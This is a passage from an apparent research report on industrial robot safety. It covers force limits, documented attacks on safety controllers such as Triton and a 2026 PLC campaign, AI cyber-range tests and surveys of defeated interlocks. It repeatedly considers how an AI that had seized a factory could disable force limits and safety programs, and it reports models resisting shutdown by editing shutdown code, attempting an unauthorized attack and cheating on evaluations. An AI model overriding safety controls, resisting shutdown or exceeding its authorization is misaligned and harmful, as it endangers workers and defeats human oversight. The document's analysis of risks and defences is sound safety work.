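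The limits correspond to the third quartile of these pain thresholds, so about three quarters of the subjects began to feel pain at or below the permitted pressure. The researchers considered pain thresholds a safe limit for healthy people because 12,047 measurements produced only 16 bruises. They warned against applying the results directly to people who are ill.

The force limits have a weaker basis: a review of 180 publications that looked for the force below which even minor injuries do not occur. The doubling for free impacts also comes from the literature, where the reported factor is usually more than two. DGUV (2019), a report on newer experiments by the Fraunhofer IFF research institute, describes most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as provisional. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports a later clinical trial of pain caused by impacts, the kind of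 evidence that the original limits lacked.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

An integrator can't set the force of an impact directly, but can set the arm's speed. ISO/TS 15066 connects the two by treating the struck body part as a spring with stiffness k. According to *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023), the document assumes that all the kinetic energy of the collision goes into the body part. A spring compressed with force F stores energy F² / 2k, so at the limit

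½ μv² = F² / 2k, which gives v = F / √(μk).

Here v is the speed of the arm relative to the person and μ is the reduced mass, which combines the robot's effective mass m_R and the body part's mass m_H:

1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H.

The document takes m_R as half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the whole load. Suppose the bench robot's moving parts weigh 20 kilograms and the gripper and housing weigh 2, so that m_R is 12. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre for the hand. For a hand that can recoil, μ is 0.571 kilograms and the limit is 280 newtons, so

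v = 280 / √(0.571 × 75,000) = 1.35 metres per second.

If the hand is trapped against the bench, it cannot recoil and behaves as though it were immensely heavy. Then μ is simply the robot's 12 kilograms, and with the clamping limit of 140 newtons

v = 140 / √(12 × 75,000) = 0.15 metres per second.

The permitted speed for a trapped hand is one-ninth of that for a free hand. But many arms back away so quickly after striking a trapped hand that they don't clamp it for long. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper named after the specification, found that the specification's definitions conflict in this case. One reading allows 280 newtons, which doubles the permitted speed to 0.30 metres per second, while another treats the contact as a free impact and allows the full 1.35 metres per second.

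Force limiting normally comes with a safety-rated speed limit because a robot may detect contact too late to reduce the peak force. In the same spring model, the force on the trapped hand peaks after (π/2) × √(μ/k), or about 0.02 seconds. The program that Rustler and colleagues wrote ran about once every 0.04 seconds, so the peak could pass before it reacted. The peak depends mostly on the arm's mass and its speed at contact, while the robot's reaction mainly determines how long the pressing continues.

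### Forces on real robots

Kirschner and colleagues tested the formula on four commercial arms. They calculated the speed at which each arm should exert no more than 280 newtons on a trapped hand, then drove it slightly slower than that, at 0.28 to 0.40 metres per second, into a measuring device as stiff as a hand. At the position closer to the base, the forces were 289, 316, 368 and 427 newtons, all above the limit. Farther out they ranged from 228 to 292. The researchers didn't test the speeds calculated for a free hand, about 1.25 metres per second, because they expected forces above 500 newtons, which could have overloaded the device.

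For the back, the formula was too cautious. The limit is 420 newtons, and the device measured 147 to 311 newtons at the same low speeds. Part of the error comes from the formula's fixed effective mass, because an arm's resistance to being stopped changes with its pose. But when the researchers used a more accurate mass for one robot, the calculated speed rose and the force on the hand reached 413 newtons.

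Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured more than 400 impacts with each of two arms. At a given speed, the force could more than double from one part of the workspace to another, and it was highest low down and close to the base. They used their measurements on the UR10e to derive an equation that predicts the force from speed and position. At 0.3 metres per second, 70 centimetres from the base and 14 centimetres above it, the equation gives about 390 newtons, although the robot's safety settings limited the force at the tool to 120 newtons. Such a setting limits how hard the arm keeps pushing, but it cannot remove the energy of 30 kilograms of moving machinery before the force peaks.

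Integrators therefore need to measure the forces in each cell. Kirschner and colleagues estimated that this takes 0.87 hours for one contact point and one body part, and more than five hours for three points and two body parts. Integrators have to repeat the measurements whenever the cell changes. If an intruder loaded a new program, unchanged force settings would not guarantee that the robot was still safe to stand beside.

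### Built-in limits and adjustable ones

Gleirscher and colleagues separate intrinsic safety measures, such as light components and flexible surfaces, from functional ones that need control equipment. Software can't change an arm's weight, but the functional limits can be changed. On the UR10e that Svarny and colleagues used, these limits covered the force and speed of the tool and elbow, the arm's power and momentum, and its stopping time and distance. DGUV notes that nearly all these robots have adjustable safety limits and that the label "lightweight" does not on its own guarantee any safety characteristic.

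Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that makes an arm react to contact as though it were lighter, which allows it to move faster under the formula. The arm's real mass is unchanged, so the higher speed would be unsafe if someone altered or disabled the controller.

The new Class I in ISO 10218-1 is for robots that are weak whatever their settings. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), by staff at Italy's workplace-accident insurer, lists three conditions: the moving parts weigh at most 10 kilograms, the tool moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and the arm exerts no more than 50 newtons. These limits apply to the most the robot can do with no safety function restraining it. To find the maximum force, the manufacturer measures how hard the arm can clamp something while pushing downwards and sideways. The standard's final draft gave the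 area of the test surface as 0.5 square centimetres in one place and 1 in another. At 50 newtons, the smaller surface gives a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre.

Ferraro and colleagues describe this force as below the onset of pain anywhere on the body. It is below every limit in the table, but half of the Mainz subjects felt pain in the chewing muscle at 15 newtons or less. A collision is also harsher than a steady push. The formula gives about 150 newtons for a trapped hand struck by a 10-kilogram arm at 250 millimetres per second, which exceeds the clamping limit but is well under the 280-newton limit for a brief impact.

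The hardware provides most of the protection, so Class I safety functions need only PL b, which a single channel can reach. An intruder could probably change these functions more easily than those of a larger robot, but would gain little.

### New work for a light arm

In assembly, force limits slow an arm down but rarely prevent the work. The bench robot would take about 3.3 seconds to carry a housing half a metre at 0.15 metres per second, instead of half a second at 1 metre per second. Over a day of small movements, this would reduce output considerably, though an AI that had the factory to itself might accept the loss. The task would also be harder without the worker, who fitted the covers.

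*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* points out that most force-limiting methods assume somebody could be within reach at any time, so leaving the limits unchanged would slow the arm even in an empty building. This would not happen in a cell where a scanner lets the arm speed up when nobody is near.

A collaborative robot's hardware limits the machining it can do. Cutting ordinary steel takes roughly 2,000 newtons per square millimetre of chip cross-section, so a cut 2 millimetres deep that removes a chip 0.1 millimetres thick needs about 400 newtons. An arm that can lift 10 kilograms is built to support about 100 newtons at its wrist. It could polish or deburr, but heavy milling would push it off its path or stall it. It could still load blanks into a milling machine, a common job for such arms.

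Weight is the clearest limit on what these robots can do, because changing the safety settings adds no motor torque. A robot still can't lift a part several times its rated load. DGUV also considers large, angular or heavy workpieces unsuitable for force-limited work, because their inertia alone normally causes contact to exceed the limits. Increasing the load at the wrist from 2 to 10 kilograms lowers the permitted speed where a hand could be trapped from 0.15 to 0.11 metres per second.

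If an intruder got past the passwords and confirmations that protect the settings, the arm could move at full speed and press as hard as its motors allow. At 1 metre per second, the formula gives about 950 newtons on a trapped hand, nearly seven times the clamping limit. The formula is too crude for that number to be exact, but the arm would clearly be dangerous. The AI could use it to work faster and press harder, but could lift hardly any more with it. The welding robots would be better for heavy lifting, since they are built to carry heavy tools and have no force limits for contact with people.

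## Security tests and recorded attacks on safety controllers

Makers' manuals describe how a legitimate user changes a safety setting, but they can't show how well the passwords, key switches and confirmations would hold up against an attacker. Evidence on that comes from laboratory attacks by researchers, flaws disclosed by makers and governments, and a few publicly known attacks on working plants. Little of it concerns robot cells. The most serious known attack struck a petrochemical plant, and the widest recent campaign hit water, energy and government sites. But those sites use safety controllers and PLCs built on the same principles as the ones in a car plant, and sometimes the same models.

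### Two robots in the laboratory

In 2017 researchers from Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro published an analysis of a controller that ABB sold with its industrial arms. They took over the controller through the network. They could then make the arm slightly inaccurate, which would spoil parts without any obvious fault, and change the robot state shown on the operator's pendant. ABB fixed the flaws they reported.

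The attack on the arm's accuracy didn't need any safety function to fail. An arm that lays a weld two millimetres off its line stays inside its zone and under its speed limit, so nothing triggers a stop. This matters for retasking because the researchers gained useful control of an arm without altering its protections. The false display matters more to someone beside the robot, because a programmer who trusts the pendant may walk up to an arm that only appears to be switched off. The programmer then depends on the gate and the enabling switch, which don't rely on the screen.

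*An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes a later test in which researchers attacked the safety functions of the MiR-100, a driverless platform that carries goods around factories. The platform has safety-rated laser scanners connected to a safety controller, which cuts power to the motors when an object comes too close. The researchers replaced the safety controller's program with an altered one, and the robot then still detected obstacles but didn't stop for them. The same access was enough to make the emergency stop useless.

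The scanners worked correctly throughout, and presumably so did the contacts in the emergency stop button, but the program that should have acted on their signals no longer did so. This robot's emergency stop was not hardwired, though the person pressing it could not have known that.

The failure was in the access protection around the safety controller, not in its hardware. The robot's internal network did not separate the controller from other devices, and whoever built the controller into the robot had not secured it against unauthorised programming. According to Zhu and colleagues, the manufacturer acknowledged the vulnerability and has since fixed it. If the fix only blocked this route to the controller, the emergency stop still depends on the controller's program, and anyone who found another route could disable it again.

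Zhu and colleagues also call today's robots easy prey even for less skilled attackers. One of the four works for Alias Robotics, a robot security company, so it has a commercial interest in that view. The manufacturer's acknowledgement is better evidence, but it covers only one product. Altering a single safety program in a laboratory is enough to show that someone other than an authorised engineer can do it, but not how common the weakness is. Researchers tend to pick equipment they expect to be able to compromise and seldom publish failed attempts. The laboratory also has no workforce, whereas somebody in a real warehouse might soon notice that a platform had stopped braking for people.

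The authors also complained that safety regulations did not require security measures. The EU's Machinery Regulation will partly close this gap in January 2027.

### Flaws that halt a controller and flaws that let someone rewrite it

When a manufacturer discovers a security flaw, it usually publishes an advisory that names the affected versions and the remedy, and a government agency often republishes the advisory. For a safety controller, the most important part is the description of what a successful attacker could do.

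In February 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Rockwell Automation GuardLogix 5380 and 5580 (Update A)*, which describes a flaw in safety controllers rated for SIL 3. A remote user without special privileges could send requests that put the controller into a major fault from which it could not recover by itself. Rockwell found the flaw and reported it to the agency. In June 2026 Rockwell disclosed a flaw with a similar effect in older GuardLogix models.

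The advisory's severity score for the flaw is 7.1 out of 10. The flaw's effect on availability (whether the controller keeps working) is rated high, and its effect on integrity (whether an attacker can alter anything) is rated none. As with the flaw disclosed in 2026, an intruder could use this one to halt production or threaten the owners with a shutdown, but not to keep the robots running with the gate open.

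Rockwell released corrected firmware for four version lines, but owners have to install it. Zhu and colleagues observe that industrial robots don't commonly get regular updates, because their owners want them to run without interruption. Updating a safety controller can also mean testing its safety functions again. Some plants will therefore still be running the old firmware.

A flaw that let an intruder rewrite a safety program would be far more dangerous. The closest recent example is a way around the check that Rockwell Automation's Logix controllers make on whoever connects to them. Rockwell published a notice about it in 2021 and referred to it again in a warning to customers in March 2026. *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*, by Tenable, which sells software for finding such flaws, rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and reports that no patch exists. Rockwell instead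 recommends configuring the controllers to require cryptographic proof of identity for every connection and leaving their mode switches in the run position.

GuardLogix safety controllers belong to the same product family, so an intruder who bypassed the identity check could also get closer to a safety program. That would not necessarily be enough to change the program, because the intruder would still have to get past the controller's internal boundary and any separate password.

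An advisory is good evidence that a flaw exists, because the maker has normally confirmed it, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone has exploited it. CISA knew of no exploitation of the GuardLogix flaw when it updated its advisory in February 2025. But the Logix flaw disclosed in 2021 entered the agency's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities only in March 2026, according to Tenable. Advisories also cover only the flaws that someone looked for and reported, so a safety controller with no advisories may be sound or may not have been examined closely.

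### Triton

The best-documented attack on a safety controller took place at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. The malware is most often called Triton or Trisis.

Such a plant has an ordinary control system that regulates pressures, temperatures and flows, and a separate safety system. When any of these passes a limit, the safety system closes valves or stops machinery to bring the process to a safe state. This plant's safety controllers were Schneider Electric's Triconex models. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report from the industrial security company Dragos, explains that a Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on each output. If one processor disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service.

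In August 2017 the plant shut down because one of its safety controllers had entered its safe state, although nothing was wrong with the process. According to *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* (*Chemical Processing*, 2018), by two consultants from the ARC Advisory Group, the owner then asked Schneider Electric for help. Investigators discovered that intruders had been trying to reprogram the safety controllers. FireEye, one of the security firms involved, traced the shutdown to the failure of a check that compares the program on the redundant processors. The consultants conclude that the intruders caused the shutdown by accident while trying to change how the safety system would respond to an emergency.

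The intruders had come through the ordinary control system, which the plant had linked to the safety system. From there they reached the engineering computer that staff used to program the safety controllers. The consultants argue that this computer should not have stayed connected to the safety system while the plant was running.

A Triconex controller also has a physical key switch that blocks changes to its program when set to the run position. Someone had left the key in the program position while the plant was operating. Dragos writes that arbitrary changes to the logic would not have been possible with the key in the run position. The consultants think the key alone could very likely have prevented the attack, though they are not certain. They add that the operators' screens should probably have alerted someone to the key's position.

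Neither account explains why the key was left turned. An engineer who expected to make more changes probably left it that way to avoid another walk to the cabinet. A key switch fully protects against an attacker on the network, but only while staff use it as intended.

Dragos describes how many owners put the safety and ordinary control systems on one network because this saves wiring and lets operators see readings from the safety sensors on their normal screens. A firewall that lets data out of the safety system but no commands in would close the route, but an engineer would then have to go to the safety workstation in person to change a program. A completely separate safety network is more secure still, but the ordinary controls then can't use the safety sensors' data. Many robot cells link the two systems more closely than the Saudi plant did, with one combined controller running both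 the welding program and the safety program.

Dragos reported in December 2017 that the malware did not rely on an inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's products. The next month, Schneider Electric announced that it had found one in older versions of the controller's firmware. The controller at the plant was about ten years old. According to Dragos, newer models were not susceptible because Schneider Electric had removed built-in accounts that owners could not control and had added certificates that the controller and the connecting computer use to prove their identities to each other.

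The intruders' ultimate goal is less certain. Dragos judged a plant shutdown the most likely outcome of an attack on a safety system, because almost any noticeable change would cause one. Causing physical damage would take detailed knowledge of the process, and other safety equipment might still prevent it. The ARC consultants argue that an intruder who already controlled the ordinary system could have shut the plant down from there with less effort, so attacking the safety controllers makes more sense as preparation for an accident that the plant could not stop. That argument is persuasive, but nobody outside the investigation can check it against the replacement program, which Dragos did not receive. In 2022 the US Justice Department charged an employee of a Russian state research institute over the attack.

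Triton came close to making a safety controller ignore the condition it is meant to detect, which is the override a worker in a robot cell would fear. It failed because something in the change went wrong and the controller went to its safe state. An AI that needed a factory to keep producing would run the same risk, because each failed attempt to alter the welding cell's safety program could leave the robots without power, and somebody might then have to go to the cell to restart them.

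Tampering could also stay hidden longer in a petrochemical plant than in a robot cell. The plant's safety system may go for years without having to act, so an altered program could go unnoticed until a real emergency. Maintenance staff open a welding cell's gate regularly, and the first worker to do so after a hostile change would see that the robots had not stopped, though possibly too late to avoid being hit.

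Triton shows that a capable group can get from a plant's ordinary controls into its safety controllers despite barriers that looked adequate on paper, but one incident isn't enough to tell how often this happens. The attack was discovered because the controllers faulted when they received the new program. Otherwise, the owners might have learned of it only during an accident, or never. Publicly known cases therefore probably overstate how often tampering with a safety controller ends in a harmless shutdown.

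### The 2026 campaign against American PLCs

Since at least March 2026, a group affiliated with Iran has disrupted PLCs at American government, water and energy sites. The main account is *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint alert (AA26-097A) that the FBI and other agencies first published in April. The July update added Schneider Electric and Siemens to Rockwell on the list of targeted makers. Some victims suffered operational disruption and financial losses.

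The July update describes one American victim in more detail. The intruders loaded an altered program into a PLC. The program kept the machine's normal operating logic but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The FBI also reports that changes to PLC programs disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could become unsafe without operators being warned. IOActive's *Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (2026), a security consultancy's analysis, treats these as one incident, but the FBI's wording leaves open whether they happened at the same site.

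The intruders in this campaign removed protections, but whether those count as safety functions depends on the definition. The models that the FBI lists as targets are ordinary PLCs, and it reports no attack on a certified safety controller. In the terms used for robot cells, the overridden instructions were implemented only in ordinary software, like the welding cell's rule about the clamps. Some victims may have had a separate safety system that would still have acted, but others may have relied on the PLC alone, in which case the intruders removed their only automatic protection.

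This attack is closer than Triton to what an AI in a commandeered factory would need, because the altered program removed the limits while the machine kept doing its useful work. An ordinary PLC has no equivalent of the comparison between redundant processors that exposed the intruders in Saudi Arabia. A plant can detect such a change by comparing the running program with a trusted copy stored elsewhere, and the July update adds guidance on finding changes hidden in reusable blocks of code.

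The intruders also falsified data on operators' screens. This weakens every protection that depends on a person noticing trouble, including the emergency stop. An operator in a distant control room sees only what the system displays. A worker beside the welding cell can see the robots move, but can't see that a limit is missing from the program.

No patch can end this campaign, because it relies mostly on controllers that their owners connected directly to the internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 5,219 exposed devices worldwide in April 2026 whose responses identified them as Rockwell's, according to IOActive. Many of these connect through cellular modems, which suggests remote sites such as pump stations. A car plant's PLCs are more likely to be behind a company firewall, but the firewall would not stop an intruder who already controlled the computers behind it.

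The agencies advise owners to take PLCs off the open internet and, on Rockwell controllers, to put the physical mode switch in the run position. Rockwell Automation had given customers the same advice in March. Almost nine years after Triton, a hand-turned switch is still a recommended defence for the same reason as before, which is that it works against an intruder who has all the passwords. Many such switches also have a position that lets software choose the mode, which removes this protection.

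A separate wave of attacks began on 27 July and reached water utilities in at least seven states, according to the security company LevelBlue. The attackers changed passwords and network settings on Rockwell PLCs, and some utilities could no longer monitor or control their equipment. *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, published by the security professionals' association ASIS International, reports that staff quickly isolated the affected systems and prevented major risks to public health. Owners of a commandeered factory could similarly be locked out of their controllers. Their quickest remedy would also be physical, such as unplugging network cables or opening a main switch, though stopping a car plant is easier than doing without a water supply.

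### An AI in a simulated industrial plant

People carried out all of these attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured whether a model could carry out a similar one by itself. It built two simulated networks, called cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a company's office network, which takes 32 steps to take over. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the other, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

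In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model, made by Anthropic, was the first to complete The Last Ones but could not complete Cooling Tower. The failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the parts of the range that resemble an office network. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the model.

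| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 attempts | not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5, from OpenAI | 3 of 10 attempts | no completion reported |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If every attempt had the same chance of success, three successes in ten would be compatible with any rate from about 7% to 65%. If the rate were 30%, an attacker who could make ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. AISI can reset its simulation after every failure, but in a working plant a failed attempt can cause a shutdown that brings investigators, as happened to the Triton group. The chance of success on the first attempt therefore matters more in a plant.

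The simulation was easier than a real plant in other ways. AISI gave the model network access at the start. The ranges are small and have no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI's accounts mention no separate safety system in Cooling Tower. The result therefore suggests that a model can sometimes take over the ordinary controls of a badly defended plant, but it doesn't show whether the model could have altered a safety controller, let alone bypassed a hardwired stop.

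In other respects the results may understate what AI can do. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the highest computing budget it allowed, and stronger models have appeared since May. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no later result for Cooling Tower, although AISI had planned harder ranges with active defences. A July post reports cheating by models in all of AISI's cyber evaluations. The list does not link the cheating to any particular success, but the finding is a reason to want details of how the model completed the three attempts.

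Those tests measure ability, since AISI instructed the model to attack. An AI that took over a factory would be acting without its owners' permission, and there is some evidence that models can act that way. AISI's list also includes an inquiry into why a later Anthropic model, Mythos 5, pursued an unauthorized supply-chain attack during the institute's testing. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown after seeing a person press a red shutdown button in the room, for example by changing the code that handled the shutdown. It did so in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

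## Surveys of bypassed interlocks and robot injuries

Few intruders are known to have reached a safety controller, but workers routinely defeat the interlocks on their own machines. Defeating an interlock means making it ineffective, so that the machine runs when it should not. The best figures on how often this happens come from Germany, where the statutory accident insurers have surveyed safety specialists twice.

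### Two German surveys

The older survey, from 2004, appears in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study of tampering with protective devices on machines. The researchers collected 940 questionnaires from people who worked in metalworking companies or inspected them. About two thirds of the respondents were inspectors or companies' own safety specialists. Respondents estimated the percentages of protective devices that workers had defeated permanently and only temporarily.

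DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a shorter survey from 2020 to 2022 of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. DGUV recruited them at trade fairs and seminars, through trade journals and on social media. Respondents estimated the share of machines with defeated safeguards rather than the share of devices defeated.

| | 2004 survey | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
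| Sector | Metalworking | All sectors |
| Share estimated | Protective devices | Machines |
| Permanently defeated | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| Temporarily defeated | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Together | 36.8% | 27.2% |

These figures are averages of informed guesses, because nobody counted devices for either survey. The 2004 answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around the average of 22.7 percent. Companies' own safety specialists put the total at about 32 percent, and the inspectors put it at 38 percent. The safety manager at Audi's Neckarsulm plant told the researchers that he could not confirm such high numbers from experience, though he assumed some devices were defeated there too.

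The fall from 37 to 27 percent is weak evidence of improvement. In wood and metal companies, the closest match to the earlier sample, the later survey estimated that 39.6 percent of machines were affected. But the earlier figure was a share of devices, which is normally lower than the share of machines, because one defeated device is enough to count the whole machine. For example, if each machine had three devices, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being defeated, 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, of machines would be affected. Defeating may therefore have become rarer, as 57 percent of the later respondents believed, but the two surveys can't show whether it did.

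Evidence from elsewhere is more limited. Suva, a Swiss accident insurer, surveyed 300 companies and found defeated protective devices in half of them. *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*, a trade article, summarises interviews at a few small and medium-sized firms that used computer-controlled machine tools. Operators, supervisors and managers there generally regarded defeating interlocks as the norm, but the researchers warned against extrapolating from so few firms.

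### Why workers do it

Apfeld and colleagues asked the 940 respondents why people bypass safeguards, and 43 percent of the reasons they gave concerned time (working faster, pressure to perform, or raising output). Convenience and badly designed machines were also common answers.

For a second questionnaire, inspectors described 202 machines where they had found a defeated safeguard or staff had pointed one out. This sample shows the conditions in which safeguards are defeated, but not how common the practice is. Defeating a safeguard took 12 minutes on average and required no special equipment in about three quarters of cases. The most common drawback of the safeguards was that they blocked the view of the work. According to the 68 people who gave a figure, clearing a fault with the safeguard working would have taken 59 percent longer on average. Their answers ranged from no extra time to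 600 percent, so a few large ones raise the average.

Where workers had defeated a safeguard for automatic running or setup, 30 to 40 percent of the machines offered no safe way to do the job without defeating it. More than half of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so the problem was not confined to old equipment. *Machine safety* (2012), from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, also attributes much of the defeating to machines that lack safe solutions for setup and troubleshooting.

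The respondents in 2020–2022 named similar tasks. Sixty-three percent chose troubleshooting and fault clearance as tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards, and just over half chose setup and repair.

Bypasses described as temporary may also last longer than that word suggests. In more than two thirds of cases where workers defeated a safeguard for a particular task, they did not restore it for automatic running.

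### How ISO 14119 treats the incentive

ISO 14119, the interlock standard, makes the designer responsible for foreseeing that people may bypass interlocks. Its European predecessor, EN 1088, required interlocks that nobody could defeat by hand or with a readily available object. ISO 14119 adds an analysis of motive, in which the designer checks whether defeating the interlock would make any task people do at the machine faster or easier, or let them see the work better.

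If an interlock would give people a reason to defeat it, the designer should first try to remove that reason, often by providing an operating mode in which people can do the task safely with the guard open. If a reason remains, the designer has to make the interlock harder to defeat, for example by mounting the switch out of reach, making it hard to remove, using coded parts, or having the control system check whether the signals from the guard are plausible.

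*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes how factories can apply the same idea to machines they already own. Users rate each incentive to bypass a safeguard as slight or significant. They rank machines by the number of incentives, using the number of significant ones to break ties, and deal with the significant incentives first. The suggested remedies include special control modes and enabling devices, as in the welding cell's manual mode.

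Making a safeguard harder for workers to defeat can leave it more exposed to an intruder on the network. Inspectors in the 2004 study listed 279 defeated safeguards. Of these, 117 were electromechanical position switches, which contain no software, though the number is high partly because such switches were very common. Coded electronic switches and plausibility checks are harder to defeat but rely on software. In DGUV's later survey, 72 percent of respondents favoured "intelligent safeguards", such as camera systems that distinguish people from machinery and controls that detect when a safeguard has been defeated. These would make protection depend more on software that somebody could alter.

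### Applying the surveys to robots

Only five of the 202 machines were robot installations. Most were machining centres, lathes, milling machines and presses, where an operator stands close to the tool and wants to see it cut. DGUV's later survey gives no separate figure for robots.

Several differences suggest that defeating safeguards is less common in robot cells. Inspectors found one defeated light curtain among the 279 safeguards and no defeated laser scanners. Robots are also concentrated in large companies, where 23 percent of machines had defeated safeguards according to the later survey, compared with 37 percent in companies with fewer than 50 employees. Better automation can also remove the motive. Audi's safety manager recalled workers defeating guards on hand-fed presses so they could clear scrap without stopping production, and said automated presses had made this unnecessary.

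However, robot cells do jam, and people defeat safeguards most often to clear a fault. The inspectors also found three defeated enabling switches, though the study doesn't link them to robots. Apfeld and colleagues add that visible tampering probably makes up more of their sample than software changes, which would matter more in a modern robot cell. Fenced robots plausibly have a somewhat lower rate of defeated safeguards than lathes, but nobody appears to have measured it.

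### Deaths and injuries

Injury records count actual events but contain little about the state of the safeguards. In 1984 a worker in the United States entered a die-casting cell without shutting off the power, and the robot's arm struck him. According to CDC (1985), the US public health agency, investigators concluded that the protection around the robot was probably less effective against deliberate than unintentional entry. CDC called this the country's first documented robot death, although later accounts include one at a car plant in 1979.

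In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the federal census of fatal work injuries by keyword and checked each match by hand. He found 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 of them involving stationary robots. In 32 cases the description includes direct contact with a robot moving under its own power. Maintenance appears in 24 of the 41 descriptions, or 59 percent. Of the 17 that specify the kind of maintenance, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

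These are largely the tasks for which German respondents reported the most defeating, but that doesn't show that the victims had defeated anything. Only 10 of the 41 descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or curtain, and Layne gives no count of defeated interlocks. In the investigated deaths he summarises, nobody had properly shut down or locked out the robot. This can happen even in a cell whose interlocks all work, for example if a worker gets in without using the gate.

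The share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 8 of 19 in the first half of the period to 16 of 22 in the second. Starting in 2011, the census allowed much longer descriptions, so some of the rise may come from better recording. The total also depends on what counts as a robot and how strictly researchers check each case. According to EHS Today, researchers at the US institute NIOSH had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, a shorter period than Layne's.

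The counts also don't give a risk per robot. Worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 a year in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017, while US deaths stayed roughly level. The risk per robot has probably fallen, but calculating it would require the number of robots in American plants and the hours people spent near them.

To study nonfatal injuries, Sanders and colleagues searched the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA and identified 77 robot-related incidents from 2015 to 2022, about ten a year. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, they call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and limbs, and for measures to reduce finger amputations. They also found the reports inadequate and ask for more structured and detailed descriptions.

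The largest dataset, from Suresh, Konda and colleagues' *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (2026), contains 1,076 claims. In 85 percent, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work. Annual claims fell by 51 percent over the period. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion injuries that no interlock would have prevented, such as a strained back from lifting robot parts.

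Suresh and colleagues classify 76 percent of the Ohio claims as involving robotic arms for collaborative applications in a shared workspace. That share is surprisingly high, because collaborative robots were rare for many years of the period. The category covers assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, so it probably includes ordinary robots that a worker was loading or tending. The claims also undercount injuries at large companies, because some of them insure themselves.

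Estimates of how many accidents result from defeated safeguards again come from Germany and cover machines in general. Respondents in 2004 attributed about a quarter of machine accidents to defeating. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) puts injuries from defeating at about 10,000 a year. Apfeld and colleagues could not check their respondents' estimate directly because the accident statistics they examined did not record defeating as a separate cause. Accidents had happened on 27 of the 202 machines in their sample, but they caution that defeating was not the only possible cause.

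### How much interlocks constrain production

Few workers would spend 12 minutes disabling an interlock that didn't get in their way. The time pressure that respondents describe is therefore evidence that interlocks constrain production, at least on the machines where workers defeat them. We can't tell from the 202 machines how many other interlocks workers leave alone because they hardly notice them.

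The lost production can also be modest. Suppose the welding cell stops ten times in an eight-hour shift, and each fault takes five minutes to clear with the interlock defeated. If clearing a fault takes 59 percent longer with the interlock working, each stop lasts about eight minutes, and the cell loses an extra half hour, or 6 percent of the shift. A manager with a production target would care about that, but the cell would still make most of its parts.

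Most of this delay arises when a person has to see or reach into the machine. An AI that had taken over the cell would face the same delay whenever a jam or tool change required a worker to go inside, but not while the cell ran smoothly with nobody inside. The surveys are therefore evidence that interlocks slow people working at machines, but only weak evidence that interlocks would limit robots working alone.

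### Defeated safeguards and their ratings

A safety function's performance level does not account for people defeating it. At the weak end of performance level d, a function tested once a year is unavailable on average about 0.44 percent of the time because of component failure. The 2004 respondents estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14.1 percent of protective devices, about 32 times that share. Even if they overestimated tenfold, defeating would leave people unprotected about three times as often as component failure does. For robots the ratio might be lower, but the performance level would still be a poor guide to how often the protection works.

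A worker who knows that a safeguard is off can be careful, at least for a while, but about 5 percent of the operators in the 2004 sample did not know that their machine had a defeated safeguard. Operators also rated the danger lower than the inspectors and safety specialists did, at 2.5 on a six-point scale compared with 4.2.

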